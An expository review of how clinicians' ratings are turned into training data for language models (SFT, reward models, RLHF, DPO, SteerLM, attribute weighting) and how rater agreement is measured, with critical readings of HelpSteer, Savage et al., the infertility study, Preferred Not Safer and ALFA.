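# Fine-tuning language models on clinicians' ratings: multi-attribute feedback and its limits

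## How ratings become training data, and how agreement between raters is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well. They then train it on far less material to change how it answers. Much of this material consists of human judgements, in which people score a model's answers or say which of two they prefer.

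Many of the people who rate answers from general-purpose assistants are contract workers with no expertise in the subject of the question, and they often give a single overall verdict. Training on such verdicts is general preference training. Developers of models for medicine and mental health increasingly use doctors, psychiatrists and therapists as raters, and often ask them to score each answer separately on several attributes, such as safety, correctness and empathy. The resulting set of scores is multi-attribute feedback.

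Clinicians are asked to rate answers mostly for practical reasons. A fluent answer with the wrong dose, for example, looks fine to a rater who does not know the right one. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that learning to predict the next word does not prepare a model for the complexity of clinical work, and that health professionals should take part at every stage, from choosing the training data to using the finished model. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) explain that mental health poses a further difficulty because no laboratory test can settle whether a reply was good. Evaluation therefore has to rest on expert judgement, even though the three psychiatrists in their study agreed poorly.

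### From prompt to trained model

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) clearly documents the usual steps for turning ratings into training data, describing how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA built a general-purpose dataset of the same name.

Building a dataset of ratings starts with prompts, the questions and requests that a model will have to answer. The HelpSteer2 team took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations, and kept only the users' side. They removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, because their raters could not have judged the answers. A model can give many different answers to one prompt because it normally picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Each HelpSteer2 prompt received two answers, always from different sources. Most answers came from NVIDIA's own models, and people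 wrote 5.9% of them.

About 1,000 American contract workers, hired through the labelling company Scale AI, then scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. Their scores often differed, so to produce one label, the team kept the three closest ratings and dropped prompts where even those differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This and other quality checks removed about half of all the ratings before training began.

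After training, the model answers new prompts and a grader scores its answers. For HelpSteer2, the grader was mostly a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A gain on such a test therefore means that another language model gave the answers higher scores. A separate test is needed to find out whether people with the relevant expertise would agree.

It also matters whether people or a model made the labels at each stage. In HelpSteer2, people made the original ratings. The team then trained a model to imitate those ratings and used it to score ten new answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, so a later round of training used the model's labels. Clinical projects use similar arrangements, and in some of them clinicians only correct or spot-check labels that a model wrote.

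### Three ways to train on judgements

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest. Developers select good answers, perhaps all those to which clinicians gave at least 4 out of 5, and train the model to reproduce them. Training adjusts the model so as to lower this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

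Here $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the example answer to it. The answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the examples and $\log$ the natural logarithm. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each token of the example answer. Ratings are used only to choose the examples. Training leaves out the bad answers, so the model has no direct way to learn what made them bad.

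A reward model makes use of both. It is a network, usually a language model with an altered last layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Most developers fit it to pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out in this form:

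$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the hidden quality of an answer, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 makes it 0.73, and a gap of 2 makes it 0.88. To fit the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, developers minimise

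$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $D$ now the set of such pairs. Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Adding the same amount to every answer to one prompt changes nothing, so a reward of 4 on one question and 2 on another are not comparable.

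Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model can drift into strange text that scores highly only because the reward model was trained on nothing like it. The whole procedure, from human preferences to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

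Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best possible solution $\pi^*$ of the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since that would mean summing over all possible answers. But the equation can also be solved for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula only contains the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid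 x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $s_\theta$ is 0 for both answers and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the input to the logistic function is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on each update.

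The only rating information standard DPO uses for each pair of answers is which one was preferred, so the six attribute scores on each answer must be reduced to a single preference before training.

### Combining several scores

Suppose two answers to a distressed user are scored from 1 to 5, with answer A getting 5 for safety and 2 for empathy, and answer B getting 3 for safety and 5 for empathy. Three reasonable rules for picking the better answer give different results.

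| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
| Weight 0.7 on safety, 0.3 on empathy | 4.1 | 3.6 | A |
| Safety must be at least 4 | passes | fails | A |

The two answers tie when safety has a weight of 0.6. The four scores don't show whether the right weight is above or below that point, and asking more clinicians to score the same answers would not help, since the scores could stay the same. Choosing the weights is a further judgement, which somebody on the development team usually makes. In a DPO dataset, the first two rules would yield the same pair with the winner and loser swapped, so the same clinical ratings would train one model to write more like A and another to write more like B.

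The weighted sum is nonetheless the standard method. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), a paper on serving users with different priorities, gives the usual definition. It assumes $d$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_d$ and weights $w_i$ that are never negative and sum to 1, and trains the model to maximise $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence and left out complexity and verbosity. They chose the weights that best separated good from bad answers in RewardBench, a public test for reward models, so in effect the people who labelled RewardBench set the weights. The choice probably made little difference, because helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, and shifting weight between two scores that rise and fall together rarely changes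 which answer wins. When scores for safety and empathy differ, as they can in the example above, the weights determine which answer wins.

A weighted sum also lets a high empathy score offset a low safety score. If that is unacceptable, a threshold can prevent it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the view that conflicting human goals have no natural merged score. Its method maximises one main objective while keeping each of the others above a minimum. Someone still has to choose the minimums. If the minimum for safety is 3, for example, A and B both pass, and B wins on empathy.

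Developers can put off deciding how to combine the attributes by training a separate reward model for each one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a separate set of human preference pairs and a separate Bradley-Terry model for every objective, then treats one objective as the goal and the rest as constraints. Keeping the clinicians' judgements separate lets developers try several weightings without collecting new ratings. But reinforcement learning still needs some rule for trading one reward against another. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies end up combining the rewards into a single number. They use fixed weights, weights that change during training, penalties for broken constraints, or formulas that prioritize whichever objective is doing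 worst. Some put each reward on a common scale before adding them, because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed range and equal weights on two of them can give one attribute most of the influence.

The remaining approach leaves the trade-off to whoever uses the model. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, introduced it at NVIDIA as an alternative to RLHF. They first trained a model to predict attribute scores, using ratings by volunteers of the Open Assistant project on qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. This model then scored other conversations, including almost 350,000 from a dataset without any attribute ratings. Next came fine-tuning with the scores as part of the input:

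$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)\sim D'}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the SFT loss over the newly scored dataset $D'$, with the list of attribute scores $v$ added. Finally, the team asked the model for top-quality answers, scored them with the prediction model, and trained once more on the scored answers. Bad answers are useful in this method because they are labeled with low scores. Both A and B could go into the training set unchanged, and a user could later ask for an answer that scores 5 on safety and 5 on empathy.

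Wang and colleagues noted that nothing in the original method forces an answer to match the requested scores. Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule to work out which answers should be likely given a request. The probability of an answer $y$ given prompt $x$ and requested attributes $a$ is proportional to $P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$, where the first factor is how well the answer fits the request and the second is how likely the model was to write it without the request. The model samples ten answers per prompt, and training moves it towards those that fit.

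Conditioning the model on the weights also saves computing. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that fixed weights require a new training run and a new copy of the model for every weighting, while one model that takes the weights as input can cover them all. In a clinical product, adjustable weights would raise the question of who may lower the weight on safety.

### HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and their successors

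The HelpSteer series is the best-known general-purpose precedent for attribute ratings, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the first version, *HelpSteer*, because existing preference datasets recorded which answer raters preferred but not why, so a reward model trained on them could learn to score long answers higher. About 200 raters scored 37,120 answers, all from one NVIDIA model, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later kept. Correctness was by far the most closely related to helpfulness. The last four attributes together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness, so they captured most, but not all, of what these raters meant by a helpful answer.

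HelpSteer2 was smaller than HelpSteer, with 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, but it had several raters per answer where HelpSteer had one. RewardBench presents 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and counts how often a reward model ranks them correctly. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 66.1% on it after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The answers had changed too, so the extra raters may not explain all of the improvement.

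A few months later, the team compared ratings with preferences directly in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The HelpSteer2 raters had also said which of the two answers they preferred and how strongly, from "slightly better" to "much better". The team trained reward models on either the ratings or the preferences, using the same prompts and answers and starting from the same Llama 3.1 model. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the best trained on preferences alone scored 92.7, too small a difference to show that either was better. Training first on the ratings and then on the preferences gave 93.7, and then extrapolating the change in the model's parameters gave 94.1.

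The model that learned only the helpfulness rating did slightly better than the one that learned all five attributes (93.0 against 92.4). The additional attributes therefore brought no gain on this test, though a benchmark that asks only which answer is better overall is poorly suited to detecting one. Raters also showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had received the same helpfulness score, which the five-point scale was too coarse to record. The usual way to convert ratings into DPO pairs, which the team had used for HelpSteer2, discards such ties and so loses these preferences.

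The same paper compared training methods, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the starting model scored 55.7. Three versions of DPO lowered the score to about 53, while reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised it to 58.6 or 85.0, depending on the algorithm. The model that scored 85.0 also gave much longer answers than the starting model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was weaker than some of the models it compared.

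The series moved away from attribute scores with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 response pairs, each with a single graded preference. Raters had to meet stricter requirements: a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. The dataset had no medical category. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also called RewardBench no longer relevant, because leading models scored above 95% on it and formatting revealed the right answer to some items. This weakens both the case for the HelpSteer2 weights and the earlier comparison of ratings with preferences, which rests on RewardBench alone.

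Later that year, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) brought attributes back as yes-or-no questions. It argued that people disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and that yes-or-no questions avoid this problem. A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted principles such as "clarity: yes" from the comments human raters had written on HelpSteer3's answers. After strict filtering, 1,414 distinct principles remained, in place of five fixed attributes. The labels are a model's interpretation of human comments, which three volunteers checked on 126 samples.

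NVIDIA's models of 2025 and 2026 still draw on this work. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used HelpSteer3 data to help train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer. The model's report cites evidence that such reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder to exploit with answers that score well without being good. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Human preferences have become a smaller part of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses them in a late stage, after long training on tasks whose results a program can check. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. A rubric is a written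 list of criteria for grading an answer, and physicians have begun to write them. The older resources are now used mainly for evaluation and comparison. *ORBIT* (2026) tests its method for steering a model on three of HelpSteer's attributes, with another language model as the judge, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses SteerLM-style training as a baseline.

### Measuring how far raters agree

All of these methods assume that a label reflects the answer and not only the rater. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major papers on RLHF report no agreement statistics. Papers that do report agreement use different statistics, whose values can't be compared directly.

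Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate agreement when most answers get the same score. Suppose two clinicians mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both mark 91 as safe, both mark one as unsafe, and each marks four as unsafe that the other marks as safe. They agree on 92% of the answers, but of the nine that at least one of them marked as unsafe, they agree on only one.

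Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions. If two clinicians each rate 95 of 100 answers safe and 5 unsafe, and agree on 92, then $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ and $\kappa = (0.92-0.905)/(1-0.905) = 0.16$. If they had each rated half the answers unsafe and still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84. A low kappa can therefore occur because the problem being rated is rare, as serious safety failures often are.

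Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In 1977 the biostatisticians Landis and Koch proposed calling agreement slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. These boundaries are arbitrary conventions. When raters give scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two raters.

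The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For one rater, and for the average of $k$ raters, it is

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2} \qquad\qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2)/k}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and $\sigma_E^2$ everything else. (Some studies leave out $\sigma_R^2$. They then measure whether raters put the answers in the same order, whatever their strictness.) If the three variances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.30 for one rater, 0.56 for the average of three and 0.81 for the average of ten. A common guideline, from the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, calls values below 0.40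 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything higher excellent. The same clinicians can thus count as poor or excellent depending on which version a paper reports, although no two of them agree any more closely. Jafari and colleagues also take 0.40 as the minimum. Other authors are stricter and start at 0.50.

Krippendorff's alpha turns the comparison around and counts disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

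$D_o$ is the disagreement observed within answers, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the answers at random. Alpha works for any number of raters, for both categories and scales, and when different people rated different answers. The usual standard is at least 0.80, and 0.667 is the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. A value below 0 means raters disagree more than expected by chance, which suggests they are applying opposed standards. For the two clinicians above, alpha and kappa are both 0.16.

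HelpSteer2 shows roughly how well ordinary raters agree. Wang and colleagues reported weighted kappa at three points: at the start of the project, after clarifying the guidelines and removing unreliable raters and outlying scores, and after dropping the answers on which raters still disagreed. They preferred kappa to alpha because their 1,000 raters seldom had many answers in common. This reason is slightly odd, since alpha can be used when raters have little overlap.

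Agreement on helpfulness and correctness started near 0.47, was just above 0.70 after the improvements and finished at 0.79. Agreement on the other three attributes was lower throughout. It rose from 0.34 to 0.55 for verbosity, from 0.29 to 0.43 for complexity and from 0.17 to 0.43 for coherence. Most of these gains came before the final filter.

Agreement varies widely between attributes, so a single figure for a multi-attribute dataset can mislead. The figure for coherence probably has the same problem as the invented safety example, because the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, which left few incoherent answers to agree about. The final filter also used only the helpfulness ratings, which favours the agreement figures for helpfulness and the closely related attribute of correctness.

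The rise reflects both real improvement and the removal of disagreements. The preference labels show the effect of removal alone, since no rater changed their mind. Their weighted kappa was 0.489 as collected. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest opinions on each pair and dropped the most contested pairs, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs without a clear winner. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 was also measured after similar filtering. Weighted kappa behaves much like a single-rater ICC, so when a clinical study reports agreement on everything its raters scored, the fair comparison is with the 0.47 to 0.49 that general raters reached on overall quality before any filtering.

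## One overall preference or one per attribute: experiments in clinical training

A hospital that adapts a small open model to its own work can train it on good answers alone or on pairs of good and bad answers. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared the two approaches on four kinds of clinical task, using Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v2. They first trained each model with SFT on the good answers and picked the best version on a separate development set. They then trained that version further with DPO, pairing each of the same good answers with a bad one. Each pair has a single verdict rather than one per attribute, so the study tests only what bad answers add to training.

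| Task | Examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: urinary tract infection, or only white cells in the urine | 800 | Physicians' diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Clinical reasoning: medical board exam questions, made open-ended | 5,161 | Exam answer key | A random wrong option from the original question |
| Summarization: a discharge note in two or three sentences | 5,250 | Summary by GPT-4 | Summary by Llama 2 7B |
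| Triage: how urgent a patient's message is, and who should reply | 1,800 | One physician's decision | The opposite decision |

The paper gives the first dataset's size as both 700 and 800, but its parts add up to 800. The examples include those held back for testing, and no task had more than 4,500 for training.

Clinicians' role in the labeling varied by task. One physician author triaged real messages from Stanford clinics. GPT-4 wrote the infection cases, and three physicians corrected them. The exam questions came with answers, and at least two physicians graded each of the trained models' answers. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, and no clinician judged the summaries at any stage.

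| Task | Measure | Llama 3: base, SFT, DPO | Mistral: base, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | F1 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning | Accuracy | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarization | Score out of 5 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Triage: who should reply | F1 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency | F1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

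The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged with the share of cases that should have been flagged and were. A perfect score is 1. The paper gives Mistral's score after SFT as 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another. For both models, DPO did significantly better than SFT on reasoning, summarization and choosing who should reply, but only Llama 3 improved on urgency. Training on summaries for 1,000 steps took about 160 minutes on one graphics processor with DPO, compared with 50 with SFT.

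Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT mostly strengthens associations between words and labels, which is enough for a task with an explicit rule, such as requiring both white cells and symptoms before calling something an infection. They think that contrasting good answers with bad ones lets a model learn the subtler patterns that triage and diagnosis depend on.

This is a conjecture, and their own data fit it only partly. Classification had almost no room for improvement after SFT, so it can't show that DPO is useless for simple tasks. Triage has only two possible labels, so once the model knows the right one, naming the wrong one adds no information. Yet DPO raised the F1 score for who should reply by 0.14 or more. That gain must come from something else, perhaps the different loss or the extra round of training. The team trained each model until its validation error levelled off, which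 makes the extra training a less likely explanation, but they ran no second round of SFT as a control.

### What the model learns from a pair

Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4's and Llama 2's summaries differ in style, so a model trained on these pairs can learn to sound like GPT-4, which was also the judge. DPO's gains over SFT were 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale, small enough that resemblance to GPT-4's writing could explain them.

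Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, observed this kind of failure in models that answer questions about medical images. Because expert preferences are expensive, developers often use the dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the model's tend to be long and explanatory. After DPO on such pairs, the model's answers matched the reference answers in length and it got better at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

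Their remedy is to start from the model's own answer and change only the medically decisive words, for example "left" to "right" for the side of a shadow on a chest X-ray, so the two answers have the same style and length. Their full method scored 69.7 on average across several imaging tests, compared with 64.5 for DPO. With a second model, the scores were 67.4 and 62.7. The full method also applies the reward only to the changed words, adds corrupted images and uses a stronger penalty for drifting, so the gain can't be attributed to the edited pairs alone.

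In a Chinese study of infertility treatment, badly built preference pairs may have sharply reduced a model's diagnostic accuracy. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 8,201 patient records from one hospital. They trained it to reproduce the physicians' recorded decisions, along with explanations written by a language model. For DPO, they then built a set of 1,678 cases, with the record as the preferred answer and the fine-tuned model's own output as the rejected one. The model named at least one correct initial diagnosis in 87.5% of test cases after SFT, but in 41.3% after DPO. Its accuracy in choosing the type of assisted reproduction rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.0%.

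Liu and colleagues blame noisy or ambiguous supervision, but the way they made the pairs suggests a more specific cause. The rejected answer covered five decisions and the reasoning behind them, and much of it was probably right, since the model's diagnoses were usually at least partly correct. In 300 of the cases, they had even selected outputs with the correct treatment and drug regimen. DPO used a single preference for the whole answer, so it could not exempt the correct parts from the penalty. Savage and colleagues avoided this problem in three of their tasks, where the rejected answer was wrong.

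The infertility team also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward that added up scores for four separately checked decisions: 0.3 each for treatment type and drug regimen, and 0.2 each for infertility type and starting dose. This raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 77.1%. But when physicians compared answers to 100 cases without knowing their source, they chose the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2% of comparisons, the reinforcement-learning model's in 26.2%, and the decisions in the patients' records in 22.7%. They rated the SFT model's reasoning as clearer and its plans as more feasible. Neither quality was part of the reward, so splitting a reward into parts doesn't help with a quality that none of the parts measures. The physicians did not rate the DPO model.

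### What clinicians' overall preferences leave out

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had data to check whether a single verdict is enough when clinicians choose the preferred answers themselves. More than 736 clinicians compared answers from 13 language models on the online platform MOOVE, without seeing which model had written which. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. For 5,168 comparisons, the team had both a clinician's overall preference and the same clinician's scores for the two answers.

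| Criterion | Preferred answer scored lower | Both scored the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 41.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the two columns together and conclude that 39% to 46% of votes carry no positive safety signal on a given criterion. But the votes in the two columns affect training differently. Clinicians rarely preferred the answer they considered more harmful, so DPO on their votes would seldom push a model in the wrong direction on harmlessness. Ties are more common. When two answers are equally harmless, a clinician has to choose on other grounds, and the resulting pair trains the model on those grounds. In 19.8% of the votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

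The other grounds are less clear. The team predicted the votes first from differences in accuracy and harmlessness, then from differences in length, clarity and completeness. The second prediction fitted slightly better (0.59 against 0.55, where 1 would be perfect). All the features together reached only 0.73, far less than the sum of the two scores, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Calling completeness a surface feature is also debatable, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

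The separate scores can be used to correct clinicians' overall votes. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a vote whenever the clinician had scored the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and the ranking of the models changed. They only evaluated existing models, so nobody yet knows whether training on the corrected votes would produce a safer model.

### ALFA: pairs that differ in one attribute

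Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, tested attribute-specific training directly. Their method is called ALFA, for "alignment via fine-grained attributes", and its subject is the follow-up questions that a clinician asks a patient before reaching a diagnosis. Drawing on research into communication and clinical interviewing, they split the idea of a good question into six attributes:

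- Clarity: the wording is unambiguous and no more complicated than necessary.
- Focus: the question goes after one specific piece of missing information. Asking about a family history of breast cancer is more focused than asking whether relatives have been ill.
- Answerability: a patient without medical training can answer it.
- Medical accuracy: the question agrees with established knowledge and guidelines.
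- Diagnostic relevance: the answer would help to narrow down the possible diagnoses.
- Avoiding bias in the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions still under consideration: the wording does not lead towards one of them.

The questions come from r/AskDocs, a public Reddit forum where people describe a health problem and others respond, some of them verified health professionals. Li and colleagues collected 17,425 conversations for their dataset, MediQ-AskDocs, and took 4,463 follow-up questions from them for training. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, rewrote each question twice for each of six attributes, once to make it better in that respect and once to make it worse, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. This gives three pairs for each question and attribute: better against worse, better against original, and original against worse. In total there are about 80,000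 pairs.

GPT-4o then judged whether each pair differed in the intended direction. It rejected 13.9% of the pairs, leaving 69,141. Removing the rejected pairs slightly raised the smaller model's accuracy on the diagnostic test described below, from 85.4% to 87.7%.

Li and colleagues combined the attributes at three different points in training.

**Pooling the data** means putting all the pairs into one training set and then running ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning. The model never receives the name of the attribute.

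**Merged reward models.** The team trains one reward model per attribute and averages their parameters into a single reward model:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\phi_k$$

Here $\phi_k$ stands for all the parameters of the reward model for attribute $k$. The team merged the parameters instead of averaging the six models' scores because averaging scores would have meant keeping all six models in memory. The merged model then supplies the reward for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

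**Merged policies.** This method keeps the attributes separate the longest. Six copies of the language model each train on the pairs for one attribute, and the team then averages their parameters in the same way. Averaging can work only because all six copies started from the same model and have not moved far from it. The copies can train in parallel, and a developer could give one of them more weight in the average without retraining.

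The most important comparison here is with what Li and colleagues call coarse training. They had Llama 3.1 rewrite the same questions to be better or worse overall, then used DPO to train models on the resulting pairs. All the models were small Llama models, with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

Two automatic tests measured the results. In one, GPT-4o compared each trained model's questions with those of the untrained model. In the other, the models interviewed a simulated patient. The simulator, MediQ, starts with part of a patient's story and lets the model ask for more. A separate, fixed model then picks one of four answers to a question about the case. There were 302 such cases, built from forum conversations by OpenAI's o1 model. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

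| Training | Win rate against untrained model | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| SFT on the forum's questions | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| SFT on the improved rewrites | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Coarse pairs, DPO | 65.9% | 83.8% |
| ALFA, pooled data, DPO | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| ALFA, merged policies, DPO | 65.0% | 87.7% |
| ALFA, pooled data, PPO | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| ALFA, merged reward models, PPO | 98.0% | 84.4% |
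| ALFA, merged policies, PPO | 64.8% | 86.8% |

As in the study by Savage and colleagues, training on pairs worked better than SFT on good examples. Li and colleagues report that ALFA reduced diagnostic errors by 56.6%, but that is the larger ALFA model's improvement over the same model before any training. Training on coarse pairs achieved most of this reduction. The larger ALFA model with merged policies made 16% fewer errors than the model trained on coarse pairs (88.1% accuracy against 85.8%).

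### How much of the gain comes from the attributes

On 302 cases, ALFA's lead over coarse training is 12 correct answers for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one. A score near 86% on a test of this size has a standard error of about two percentage points, so either lead could be due to chance, though both favor ALFA. The answer key is also uncertain. When health professionals answered the questions, their majority vote agreed with o1's answer on 88.6% of them, which leaves about 34 in dispute. On MedQA, a separate set of exam questions, ALFA models generally matched or beat the coarse model.

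The amount of data also differed. The coarse model had 12,939 pairs and ALFA had 69,141, more than five times as many, although both started from the same 4,463 questions. When policies were merged, each of the six copies was trained on only 10,000 to 12,500 pairs, about as many as the coarse model, but the final model still draws on all 69,141. Averaging several fine-tuned models can also improve results, whatever they were trained on. A fairer comparison, which Li and colleagues did not run, would be to rewrite every question six times as simply better or worse, train six coarse models on the results and average those models.

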